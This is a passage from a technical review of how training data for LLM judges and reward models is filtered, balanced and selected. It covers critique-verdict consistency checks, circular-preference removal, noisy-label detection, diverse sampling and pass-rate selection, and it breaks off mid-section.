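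Zhang and colleagues tested critiques more directly. They had three small chat models revise their own answers using critiques from the team's seven-billion-parameter judge, then scored the revisions on three chat benchmarks. All three models improved, by 1 to 3 points on average, whereas critiques from an earlier judge, RISE-Judge, made two of them worse. Filtering training data without checking the critiques can therefore still produce a judge that writes useful ones. However, Zhang and colleagues also required every critique to analyze the user's request and each answer's strengths and weaknesses before giving a verdict, which may have helped as much as the filter.

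### Checking that the critique supports the verdict

The judge developer Atla chose each verdict first, then had a model write a critique to support it. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes the method, which produced 577,000 training examples from 16 public datasets. For each labelled example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the right verdict and another arguing for a wrong one. In a pairwise comparison, the wrong verdict favored the answer that the label rejected. For a rating from 1 to 5, it was a score at least two points from the label, so an answer labelled 2 might get a critique defending a 4 or a 5.

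Each example thus yields the contrasting pair that DPO needs, however easy or hard the teacher would have found it.

Sometimes the model wrote a critique that didn't support the verdict it had to defend, for instance praising the first answer and then choosing the second. This happened in 0.8% of the outputs with the right verdict and 23.7% of those with the wrong one. Presumably the model was less able to argue for a wrong verdict and tended to argue for the right one instead. Some of the 0.8% may be mislabelled examples, where the verdict labelled as right was actually wrong.

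Atla then took the outputs with the right verdict, prompted a model to check each critique against its verdict, and removed the inconsistent ones. In about 3,000 benchmark evaluations, the trained judge's critique and verdict disagreed roughly 0.1% of the time. That rate is very good, but the filter may not be the reason, because Atla reports no judge trained without it and few of the right-verdict outputs were inconsistent before filtering.

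The mismatched outputs that Atla left in, which pair a sound critique with a wrong verdict, could have helped or hurt the judge. DPO makes each of these outputs less probable as a whole, which discourages the judge from contradicting itself but also discourages some good reasoning.

Checking that a critique agrees with its verdict doesn't catch wrong labels. A model given a wrong label writes a fluent defence of the worse answer, which agrees with the verdict and so passes. A critique that invents a flaw in the losing answer also passes. Rejection sampling requires the model to reach the label without being shown it, which is some evidence for the label if the model is good and the number of attempts is small. Developers who generate critiques from given labels need to check those labels first.

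### Removing circular preferences

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong, because no ranking of the three answers fits them all. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such contradictions to filter training data in *ELSPR*.

For each question, a judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. If it picks the same winner both times, the software draws an arrow from the loser to the winner. If its choice changes with the order, the software records a tie and draws arrows both ways. The result is a tournament graph.

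The software then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of answers in which a path of arrows leads from any answer to any other. A group of three or more that aren't all tied contains contradictory preferences. The software discards the arrows inside the group and ranks its members again by the number of arrows that pointed at each one, which is its number of wins plus ties. Answers with equal numbers are tied. Only verdicts that fit the new ranking stay in the training set.

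In the circle of three answers above, the judge compares each pair in both orders, which gives six verdicts. Each answer wins one pair, so the new ranking is a three-way tie, and the filter removes all six verdicts because each named a winner. If the judge had preferred A to C, A would have won two pairs, B one and C none. With no circle, the filter would have kept all six verdicts.

The software also removes both verdicts when they contradict each other in an isolated tie, so some of what ELSPR filters out is ordinary position bias.

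Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models to the open-ended requests in the benchmark AlpacaEval. The filter removed about a fifth of its verdicts. They fine-tuned one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the verdicts and another on the filtered set, then tested both judges on answers from seven other models. Filtering reduced the share of answers involved in circular preferences from 64.3% to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max. A second measure, which rises as the preferences get further from a clean ranking, fell from 0.811 to 0.723. Agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6%, and rank correlation by 0.01.

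The rates of circularity exaggerate how inconsistent a judge is. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one bad pair out of 21 creates a path of preferences from every answer to every other, so all seven count as circular and the rate is 100%. ELSPR would remove the bad pair. It would also remove two correct comparisons, one between the top two answers and one between the bottom two, because the answers in each pair have equal numbers of wins.

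The discarded verdicts were nonetheless poor on the whole. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a human check to the final version of *ELSPR*. The model's verdict matched human judgment on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the retained data. The human annotators also agreed with each other less often on the discarded data, 34.4% of the time compared with 52.6% on the retained data.

If those figures hold for the whole set, removing a fifth of the data raised the share of verdicts that humans would endorse from about 75% to 81%. Yet the judge's agreement with humans hardly changed. One likely reason is that scattered mistakes have no pattern for a judge to learn, so they partly cancel out in training. Another is that people disagree so much about these examples that no judge could score very high. The filter clearly makes a judge more consistent, but the evidence that it also makes the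 judge more accurate is weak.

Some circular preferences may not be mistakes, because a judge can have several criteria that favour different answers. It may prefer answer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. A more specific rubric that sets which criterion takes priority would be a better remedy than deleting the verdicts.

ELSPR misses any bias that the judge applies consistently. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks every set of answers by length and never produces a circle. The method also needs several answers to each question and a verdict on every pair in both orders, or 182 verdicts for 14 answers. Most public preference datasets have two answers per question, which is too few to form a circle.

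### Asking again

A developer with only two answers per question can still have the judge compare them in both orders and drop the pair if the winner changes. This check works well against position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer fails it every time. It is mediocre at filtering out guesses, since a judge that guesses still passes half the time.

Agreement across orders is stronger evidence that a verdict is correct when the judge is more accurate. If its errors in the two orders are independent, a judge that is right 90% of the time would give the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs, and nearly 99% of those verdicts would be correct. At 60% accuracy, it would give the same verdict on 52% of pairs, and 69% of those would be correct. Assuming independence makes consistent verdicts look more reliable than they are, because a judge that accepts a false claim in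 an answer will make the same mistake in either order.

Filtering out verdicts that change with the order of the responses may not be necessary if the aim is only to make the trained judge consistent. FARE's rejection sampling did not include this check, yet agreement across orders rose after training from 73% to 82% for the smaller model and from 78% to 83% for the larger one. Xu and colleagues saw consistency improve steadily during training and attribute this to the amount of data. A developer whose labels come from a biased judge would still want the check.

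Several different judges can vote instead. Zhang and colleagues labeled their test set, JudgerBenchV2, by majority vote of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, reasoning that any single judge, human or model, has biases. The same method could label or check training data. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right just 65% of the time, so voting helps least on subjects where the judges are often wrong, which is where the developer most needs it.

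Two of those three voters also come from the same company, so they can outvote Qwen with a mistake they share. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of any judge on JudgerBenchV2, ahead of Qwen3-235B, but Qwen led by six points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The benchmarks cover different material, so the reversal proves little, but a judge that voted on the labels has an obvious advantage when tested against them. Liu and colleagues' experiment with two GPT teachers also suggests that related models can agree because they share a bias. Keeping only the examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict did not remove the bias towards GPT-4's writing.

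### Labels that contradict similar examples

Statistical methods for noisy labels check each label against the rest of the dataset. If nine similar answers have high scores and a tenth has a low one, the tenth label is suspect. The work described here concerns reward models, but wrong labels are much the same problem for judges.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common wrong labels are in five public preference datasets, using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

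These rates are estimates, not counts of confirmed mistakes. When a label has two possible values, a rate near 50% may just mean that the tool couldn't predict the labels, either because they are bad or because the answers differ only subtly. Still, the rates vary enough to matter when a developer chooses sources. Xu and colleagues used the part of HH-RLHF on harmful requests and treated its labels as correct in their rejection sampling.

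Wrong labels harm training in a simple way. If ρ is the probability that the label on a given input is wrong, the expected loss on that input is

(1 − ρ) · L(right label) + ρ · L(wrong label)

where L measures how far the model's score is from a label. Training reduces the whole sum. At ρ = 0.4, two-fifths of the weight is on fitting the wrong score.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, gives suspect examples no weight. It relies on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to match one collection of things to another. On one side are the labelled examples, and on the other are the reward model's current predictions for the same examples. Matching example i to prediction j has the cost

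‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

Here z is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a prompt and its answer, r is the label, r̂ is the model's predicted score, and ℓ is the penalty for a difference between r and r̂. The value for a match is low if the examples are similar in meaning and the label is close to the prediction.

The suspect low score among nine high ones has no close match, because the model predicts high scores for similar answers and low scores only for answers that mean something else. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match that score anyway. SelectiveRM has to match only a fraction κ of the total, so the solver leaves out the cases that match worst, and they don't affect that training step. SelectiveRM repeats the matching at each step, so an example excluded early can return once the model's predictions improve.

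To test their method, Pan and colleagues took the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise, deliberately flipped some of the training labels, and left the test labels unchanged. With their method, the reward model's mean squared error fell from 0.083 under ordinary training to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of the 15 or so older methods they tried reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so most of the benefit comes from handling the noise at all and relatively little from the choice of method.

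They also tested the parts separately. Leaving examples out, without using similarity in meaning, lowered the error to 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Using similarity but matching every example gave 0.067, 0.116 and 0.072. Exclusion therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Chat models trained with the improved reward model also did somewhat better on three safety benchmarks.

The developer has to choose κ, and the best value is about 1 minus the share of wrong labels. That share is known in an experiment with deliberately flipped labels, but it is hard to estimate for a real dataset. The method's mathematical guarantee bounds the error only on the examples the solver keeps.

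Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a more basic limit because it assumes correct labels fit the rest of the data better than wrong ones do. If annotators consistently overrated long answers, the wrong labels would agree with one another, and an accurate label on a long bad answer would look like the outlier. A judge developer could adapt the method by training a small reward model on the candidate pool and dropping the labels that don't fit, but Pan and colleagues did not train a judge this way.

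### One check on the invented pool

The invented pool has 80,000 chat pairs and 20,000 mathematics pairs, with 10% of the labels wrong in each subject. Suppose the developer has a second judge compare each pair once and keeps only the pairs where the judge's verdict matches the label. This judge is right 90% of the time on chat and 60% on mathematics, and its errors are independent of the label errors.

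Keeping only the labels that match a check's verdict retains correct labels when the check is correct, but it also retains wrong labels when the check is wrong, because a pairwise comparison has only one possible wrong verdict.

| | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels before the check | 72,000 | 18,000 |
| Wrong labels before the check | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Right labels kept | 64,800 | 10,800 |
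| Wrong labels kept | 800 | 800 |
| Total kept | 65,600 | 11,600 |
| Share of kept labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Right labels thrown away | 7,200 | 7,200 |

A short rule gives the same answer. If the check is right with probability a, it multiplies the ratio of wrong labels to right ones by (1 − a)/a. The ratio falls from 1:9 to 1:81 on chat, where a is 0.9, and to 2:27 on mathematics, where a is 0.6.

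The check removes 90% of the wrong chat labels and discards 10% of the right ones, a trade-off most developers would accept. On mathematics, it discards 7,200 right labels to remove 1,200 wrong ones. Mathematics also shrinks from 20% of the pool to 15%, although its labels were initially no worse than the chat labels. A check that is right only half the time would discard half the examples and leave the share of wrong labels unchanged.

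The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they often aren't. The labeller and the second judge may be related models, or both may be biased towards long, confident-sounding answers. Suppose the second judge is still right on 90% of chat pairs, but repeats the labeller's mistake on half of the 8,000 mislabelled ones. Then 4,000 wrong labels pass the filter instead of 800. The judge's other 4,000 errors remove correct labels, leaving 68,000. The filtered set has 72,000 chat examples, and 5.6% of their labels are wrong.

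The developer would see this as good news, because the check now agrees with 90% of the chat labels, up from 82% when the errors were independent, and the filtered set is larger. If the two models shared every error, they would agree on every pair and the filter would remove nothing.

On mathematics, filtering with a second judge can make the data worse if that judge shares the labeller's errors. If 10% of 20,000 labels are wrong, and the second judge repeats 80% of the labeller's mistakes but is right on 60% of pairs overall, the filter keeps 1,600 wrong labels and 11,600 right ones, which raises the share of wrong labels to 12.1%. A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong labels than of the right ones, and a weak judge that shares the labeller's errors may not do that.

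The developer can't detect shared errors from agreement rates, so they need evidence from a source that doesn't share the models' errors, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a person. A careful reader who checks 200 of the surviving chat examples should find two or three wrong labels if the models' errors were independent, and about eleven if half of the errors were shared.

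## Keeping the examples diverse

A training set can be too narrow even if every label is correct. In the invented pool, the filter cut the share of mathematics examples from 20% to 15%, and a developer who checked only the label error rate would not have noticed.

### What can vary

| What varies | What goes wrong if it is narrow | How a test reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The judge applies the standards of one subject to another | Accuracy is low on subjects missing from the training set |
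| Evaluation task | The judge can compare answers but not rate or verify them | Accuracy is near guessing on the other tasks |
| Rubric | The judge applies the criteria it learned in training, whatever the rubric | The verdict stays the same under a rubric that should reverse it |
| Prompt wording | The judge depends on familiar phrases | The verdict changes when the tester paraphrases the prompt |
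| Generators | The judge recognizes models' styles instead of weighing their answers | Accuracy drops on answers from new models, or on pairs by a single model |
| Quality gap between answers | The judge learns only obvious differences | Accuracy drops on close pairs |
| Balance of verdicts | The judge favors the most common verdict | Accuracy is high for one verdict and low for the others |

The evidence is clearest for balancing the verdicts. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter judge to decide whether each step of a mathematics solution is sound. They labelled each step by having a model finish the solution 16 times from that point and comparing the success rate with the previous step's. About 56.5% of the labels were "correct", so they discarded correct steps until the two labels were equally common. They also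 trained a judge without this balancing.

The balanced judge scored 60.5 on ProcessBench and the unbalanced one 47.9. On the benchmark's MATH problems, the unbalanced judge did better on correct solutions (80.2%, compared with 72.6%) but found the error in only 41.6% of faulty ones, compared with 62.6% for the balanced judge. A small surplus of correct examples can have this effect because a judge that answers "correct" when in doubt earns slightly more reward, so training makes it give that answer more often. Once all its attempts at an example give the same verdict, GRPO can no longer use that example to correct the judge. Xiong and colleagues tested balancing only with reinforcement learning, and SFT may be less sensitive to imbalance.

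Training a judge to rate one answer at a time can go wrong in a similar way. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, first trained a judge to score tool calls, but it learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training set instead of analyzing the answers. They then switched to pairwise comparison.

A judge can also rely on stylistic differences between the models that wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct short solution in 87.2% of pairs written by two different models, but in 73.6% of pairs written by one model. For the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 80.8% and 57.7%. The gap was much smaller for long solutions. Taking both answers in a pair from the same model removes the stylistic clue, and using many models, such as the 12 that generated FARE's answers, makes it less reliable.

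A judge's accuracy may drop on new data because of the questions or because of the models that generated the answers. To distinguish these causes, Singh and colleagues tested judges both on unseen questions and on new answers to training questions, and kept weak and strong generators separate.

The second version of Prometheus learned two evaluation tasks, single rating and pairwise comparison. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it agreed with the reference scores on FeedbackBench better than any other model tested, including GPT-5 mini. But FeedbackBench comes from the same collection as Prometheus's training data. At judging whether answers to science questions were right or wrong, Prometheus scored 56.5%, where guessing scores 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model of the same size with no judge training, scored 69.6%.

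Rubrics can vary in wording or in content. Anugraha and colleagues gave each pairwise example one of three rubrics at random, but all three amount to "the preferred answer is better than the other one". Varying the wording may stop a judge from depending on a particular phrase, but it gives the judge no practice in applying new criteria. Their single-rating examples had real criteria, which came from the source dataset or from GPT-4.1 mini. *mR3* (2025), a similar multilingual project, started from over 3 million examples in 125 languages and had GPT-4.1 write several English paraphrases of each rubric.

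### Removing near-duplicates

Near-duplicates make a set look larger and more varied than it is. Andrei recommends finding them by n-gram overlap, the technique developers also use to find leaked test questions. For two questions, the overlap is

(n-grams in both) / (different n-grams in either)

and the developer drops one of the two if the result is above a chosen threshold.

With n = 3, "What is the capital of France" and "What is the capital city of France" share 2 of their 7 distinct three-word sequences, an overlap of 0.29. "What is the capital of Peru" has a different answer, but it shares 3 of 5 sequences with the first question, an overlap of 0.6.

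Embeddings also catch paraphrases, which word overlap misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Two examples with the same question may contain different errors, such as an arithmetic slip in one and a misreading of the question in the other, so they are not always duplicates for a judge. Anugraha and colleagues kept only one example per question in their yes-or-no data, with either the right answer or the wrong one, to avoid redundancy. This keeps the dataset smaller, but a judge trained on both answers to the same question has to use the answer to get the verdict right.

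### Clustering and sampling

Clustering sorts examples into groups by meaning. The common method, K-means, places k center points among the embeddings, assigns each example to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The developer can then sample from every group so that a large one does not dominate the sample. Andrei also suggests looking at a map of the embeddings to find areas with few examples and making new examples for them, but reports no test of this.

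Anugraha and colleagues used clustering to choose 20,000 examples from a pool of over 4 million:

1. They set a quota for each source dataset by hand, to balance subjects and evaluation tasks.
2. A model computed an embedding of each example's instruction and input.
3. Software divided each dataset into between 3 and 10 clusters. It chose the number with the highest average silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is an example's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster.
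4. It filled the first quarter of each cluster's places with the examples nearest the center, which are the most typical.
5. It filled the remaining places one at a time, each time taking the example x with the highest value of

0.5 · sim(x, center) − 0.5 · (highest sim between x and any example already chosen)

where sim is cosine similarity. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to the center and 0.8 to an example already chosen, and another has 0.7 and 0.3. They score 0.05 and 0.2, so the software takes the less typical but fresher one.

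After further filtering, about 14,000 examples remained. Anugraha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on this diverse set and compared it with a version trained on a random sample. On RM-Bench, a pairwise benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety, the model trained on the diverse set scored 83.5. The one trained on the random sample scored 77.0, which was lower than the 81.5 Qwen3-14B scored before fine-tuning. The order was the same on three other benchmarks.

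This is the best direct evidence that diverse sampling helps a judge, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. A random draw from 4 million examples could differ from the diverse sample in its mix of datasets as well as its clusters, and Anugraha and colleagues don't say whether the random sample followed the same quotas.

Their later accuracy filter also raised the share of pairwise examples in which the first answer was better from about 50% to 55%, so the balance of verdicts is worth rechecking after every filter.

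### Balancing several features at once

Sampling evenly across subjects may still leave mostly easy pairs, or mostly pairs where the first answer wins. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, therefore balanced three features together. They started from the 100,000 records of JudgeLM, each with a question, two answers and a score for each answer:

1. K-means on text embeddings assigned each record to one of 16 subject clusters, such as creative writing, programming or health.
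2. The two scores gave each record a difficulty label (easy, medium or hard) and a winner label (first answer, second answer, tie or both bad). Presumably, closer scores meant a harder record.
3. The software sampled from every combination of cluster, difficulty and winner, a method called stratified sampling, and left out the records where both answers were bad.

With 16 clusters, three difficulty levels and three usable winner labels, there are up to 144 combinations. The sample had 7,900 records.

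| | Original 100,000 | Sampled 7,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.9% | 38.9% |
| Medium | 38.0% | 44.3% |
| Hard | 6.1% | 16.8% |
| First answer wins | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| Second answer wins | 44.8% | 48.9% |
| Tie | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Both bad | 10.8% | 0% |

A hard record had about a 22% chance of selection, and an easy one about 5.5%. This made the sample more even than the original data, though still far from even. Strict balance would have made a third of the sample hard, and the original data had enough hard records (6,100) for that. The largest cluster, text editing and similar language tasks, still made up 16.6% of the sample, while most other clusters each made up 4 to 6%.

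If difficulty is measured by how close the teacher's scores for the two answers are, the hardest records are also the ones where the teacher's choice of winner is least certain.

### Varying what should not change the verdict

Some features should not influence a judge's verdict. Yang and colleagues varied the order, length and formatting of the answers, the style of reasoning, and the teacher model that supplied the judgment, while keeping the meaning of each example the same. If length varies while the correct verdict stays the same, length no longer helps the judge predict the verdict.

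After SFT, they used these altered examples for DPO. In each pair, the good output follows the rubric and ignores the alteration, while the bad output is swayed by it. For example, when a wrong answer is padded with empty sentences, the good output still rejects it and the bad one now prefers it. The good outputs came from a stronger teacher judge, and the bad ones came from the judge in training or a weaker one. A teacher that favors long answers would therefore weaken this training.

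In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge compared pieces of content and also rated each one separately, and it received more reward when its comparisons and ratings agreed.

The table gives the share of verdicts that match the reference for the eight-billion-parameter FairJudge, the model it started from, and a version trained without the DPO stage.

| Test set | Starting model | FairJudge | Without DPO |
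|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (human labels) | 69.6% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| JudgeLM | 73.8% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| FairJudge's own benchmark | 66.4% | 71.5% | 68.2% |

The PandaLM result is the most convincing because people supplied the labels and the other two test sets resemble the training data. On RewardBench, agreement rose from 82.1% to 84.8%. Single ratings and comparisons of the same answers agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%, so about a third of the judgments still conflicted.

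Yang and colleagues removed each training stage in turn, and every removal lowered agreement on all three test sets. But they didn't test what the balanced sampling contributed, which would have required training a judge on 7,900 random records or on all 100,000. The nearest comparison is JudgeLM-7B, which was trained on all 100,000 and scored 78.0% on its own test set, almost the same as FairJudge. However, JudgeLM started from an older model, and FairJudge's examples had new rubrics and reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of balancing. The results also don't include a direct count of how often FairJudge changes its verdict when someone alters order, length or format.

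Chen and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, but only for length. They trained six small multimodal models on ordinary preference pairs, with and without 13,000 added pairs in which length and correctness vary independently. The added pairs raised accuracy by 8 to 23 points on the part of their benchmark that tests length bias. Ordinary data alone left three of the six models worse than before training. For instance, LLaVA-v1.6 fell from 40.9% to 23.2% on ordinary data but reached 46.0% with the added pairs.

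All of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because many test pairs set a bare correct answer against a long, persuasive wrong one. The added pairs introduced new reasoning problems, so some of the gain may have come from their content. Still, the improvement was largest where the theory predicts it would be, and scores on two established benchmarks mostly moved by less than a point.

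### Balanced selection against random selection

Li, Tu and colleagues tested their sampling separately. Their ToolRM judges compare two tool calls. The candidate pairs came from seven public datasets, with answers by five models. Software scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its calls matched the correct ones, so an answer that used the right tool but got one of two arguments wrong would score 0.5.

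The selection balances source and strength of preference, and favors complex tasks:

1. The strength of a preference is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. Software sorts the pairs into ten bands by strength, from barely different to completely different.
2. It groups the pairs by source and band, which gives up to 70 groups.
3. Within each group, it ranks the pairs by complexity, which is the number of tool calls in the correct answer plus the number of their arguments.
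4. It takes small groups whole and divides the remaining places equally among the larger ones, starting with the most complex pairs.

For example, to choose 30 pairs from groups of 4, 10 and 50, the method takes all 4, then all 10, then the 16 most complex of the 50.

Li, Tu and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model separately on 30,000 pairs chosen by balanced selection and on 30,000 random pairs. Consistent accuracy on their tool-use benchmark rose from 57.6% before training to 71.9% with balanced selection and 67.2% with random selection. Random pairs gave about two-thirds of the improvement that balanced pairs did.

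The remaining 4.6 points may come more from difficulty than from diversity, because average complexity was 5.83 in the balanced set and 4.43 in the random one. When the researchers enlarged the balanced set from 30,000 pairs to 40,000, the number of different tasks rose but average complexity and accuracy fell, which also suggests that difficulty mattered more. To isolate the effect of diversity, they would have needed to compare the balanced set with a random sample of the same average complexity.

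Sampling evenly across categories can also make the labels less accurate. In the invented pool, the filter with independent errors left 2.1% of the labels wrong overall, but 6.9% in mathematics. If the developer keeps all the mathematics pairs and an equal number of chat pairs, the overall share of wrong labels rises to 4.1%, because mathematics pairs now make up more of the data.

### Measuring diversity

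*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data for language models in general, describes low-diversity data as a cause of false patterns and poor results on unfamiliar inputs. It groups the measures of diversity by method, and three of them are easy to compute:

- **Cluster coverage** is the share of clusters that contain enough examples. Developers often add a measure of how evenly the examples spread over the clusters, such as the variance of the counts.
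- **Average embedding distance** is the mean of 1 − sim(x, y) over all pairs of examples.
- **Share of unique word sequences** is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams.

Coverage, average distance and the share of unique sequences can each mislead as measures of diversity. Coverage depends on how many clusters the developer asked for. Average distance can be almost the same for very different sets. If half the examples are near-copies of one question and half are near-copies of an unrelated one, the average is about 0.5, almost the same as for fifty distinct topics at a distance of 0.5 from one another. Typing errors raise the share of unique sequences. That share also tends to fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur, so it is useful only for comparing sets of similar size.

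A more serious problem for judges is that these diversity measures usually describe the requests, while the judge's work depends on how the answers differ. Anugraha and colleagues, for instance, left the answers out of their embeddings. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained their self-taught judge on varied requests, but every worse answer had the same kind of fault, which was that it answered a different request. Measuring the diversity of the requests would not have revealed this.

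Five pairs of answers to the same question may each be decided by a different flaw: a false fact, a missed instruction, a bad inference, an invented source or an unsafe suggestion. Comparing only the questions would mark these pairs as duplicates, though each requires a different judgment. A developer could have a model record the deciding flaw in each pair, then count how often each flaw appears in each subject. Someone would need to check the count by hand, since a model that misses a flaw when judging will probably also miss it when tagging.

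## Picking the examples and datasets that improve the judge most

Even an accurate, varied pool of examples can waste most of the training time, because the judge already handles many of them and has little chance of getting others right. Developers can select useful examples individually, or they can test whole datasets to see which ones raise the judge's scores.

### Pass rates

To measure an example's pass rate, a developer has a judge evaluate it several times and counts the share of verdicts that match the label. If the judge is right with probability p, the variance of the right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning is

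p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the judge is always right or always wrong. GRPO learns nothing from a group of n samples that all earn the same reward, which happens with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight samples all earn the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
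| 0.95 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |

The table is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.05 gives the same result as 0.95. At either value, the developer obtains eight written critiques and gets nothing useful from them two times out of three.

An easy example still teaches the judge something when it gets a verdict wrong. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group with seven right verdicts and one wrong one, the wrong output gets a score of about −2.6 and each right output about +0.4. In an evenly split group, every output gets +1 or −1. The main problem with easy examples is that they rarely produce groups with both right and wrong verdicts.

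This argument applies to reinforcement learning, and to DPO when the contrasting outputs are sampled. SFT can train on an example with a pass rate of 1, although a judge trained on its own correct outputs presumably learns little from an example it always gets right.

### Selecting and ordering by pass rate

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) selected their reinforcement learning data by pass rate. Their judge rates one answer at a time but is trained on preference pairs. For each pair, it rates each answer several times. A rating of the better answer earns a reward if it is above the worse answer's average, and a rating of the worse answer earns one if it is below the better answer's average.

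The initial 73,381 pairs came from public datasets. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct evaluated each pair eight times, and the 20,853 pairs (28%) it got right between one and six times were kept. Another 17,817 pairs, whose answers a larger Qwen model had scored more than two points apart, went into an earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. Nearly half of the original pairs went into neither set.

The share of pairs that fell in the band was 45% for the code pairs and 42% for HelpSteer2, but only 16% for OffsetBias and 12% for the safety collection WildGuard. Many pairs in the last two were probably too easy, since about half of OffsetBias and 61% of WildGuard went into the SFT set, where the answers had to be far apart. HelpSteer2's high share may reflect doubtful labels as much as useful difficulty, because its labels come from people, who often disagree.

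Training raised the score of the judge's eight-billion-parameter version from 78.1 to 84.3 on RewardBench and from 71.0 to 78.7 on RM-Bench. We don't know how much of these gains came from the band, because the main ablations by Jian and colleagues vary the rubric, the reward and the amount of label noise, all on data selected in the same way.

The pass rates also came from a different model than the trained judges, which were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. A pair that one model gets right five times out of eight may be far too easy or too hard for another. The judge's own pass rate would be a better guide, but it changes as the judge learns.

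Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in FARE by taking pass rates from the judge's latest outputs, which their rejection sampling already produced. They ordered the examples in each batch by pass rate, so the judge trained first on those where all four of its verdicts were right and last on those where only one was.

| Order of training, eight-billion-parameter judge | Average of five pairwise benchmarks | ProcessBench (finding wrong steps) |
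|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Random | 61.5 | 53.4 |

The ordering made almost no difference to pairwise comparison but added 4.6 points at finding wrong steps. Some of that gain may be chance, because ProcessBench scores in the same group of trials moved by up to six points when the team changed another setting.

One possible reason is that lucky guesses pass rejection sampling more often in pairwise comparison than in finding wrong steps. A judge learns little from the critique behind a lucky guess, wherever it comes in the order, while the hard examples of finding wrong steps probably contain better reasoning. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

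### What a middling pass rate can mean

A pass rate measures how often the judge agrees with the label. In pairwise comparison, a judge can agree half the time because the answers are about equally good, because one is better but the judge can't tell which and is guessing, or because the label is wrong and the judge only partly understands the pair. The pairs where the judge is guessing are the most worth training on, since they have a right verdict that it has not yet learned to reach.

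Suppose a judge is right with probability a on every attempt, and k of its n verdicts match the label. The odds that the label is wrong are then multiplied by

(a / (1 − a))^(n − 2k)

If four of the eight verdicts match, the exponent is zero and the odds don't change, however good the judge is. If only one matches, the exponent is 6. In the invented pool, where 10% of labels are wrong, that result from a mathematics judge that is right 60% of the time raises the chance of a wrong label to 56%. The same result from a chat judge that is right 90% of the time makes a wrong label almost certain.

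A band from 1/8 to 6/8 can therefore select mislabeled pairs disproportionately. With the 90% judge, a correctly labeled chat pair lands in the band 19% of the time, because the judge usually gets seven or eight verdicts right, while a mislabeled pair lands there 57% of the time.

| Chat pairs in the invented pool | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any selection | 72,000 | 8,000 | 10% |
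| After the band alone | 13,500 | 4,600 | 25% |
| After a second judge's check, then the band | 12,100 | 460 | 3.6% |

The last row starts from the 64,800 right and 800 wrong labels that passed the second judge's check when the two judges' errors were independent. Cleaning the labels before measuring difficulty makes a large difference here, but it would help less if the judges shared their mistakes.

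Real judges tend to repeat the same verdict on a given pair more often than this calculation assumes, which would push more of the wrong labels down to 0/8, outside the band. But the general direction should hold, because a low pass rate on most pairs that a competent judge finds easy suggests a problem with the label.

Random labeling errors may do limited harm. When Jian and colleagues flipped 10 to 20% of their labels at random, their judge's best RewardBench score was higher than with the original labels. This is a generous measure because it takes the highest point of each training run. They suggest that mild noise kept the judge from relying on shortcuts. When they flipped 50%, leaving no information in the labels, an ordinary reward model fell to chance, while their judge dropped and then partly recovered. The recovery can't have come from the labels, so it presumably came from what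 the judge had learned in the SFT stage. Selecting examples by difficulty band gathers less random mistakes, which could be more harmful.

A few checks can separate the causes of a 50% pass rate:

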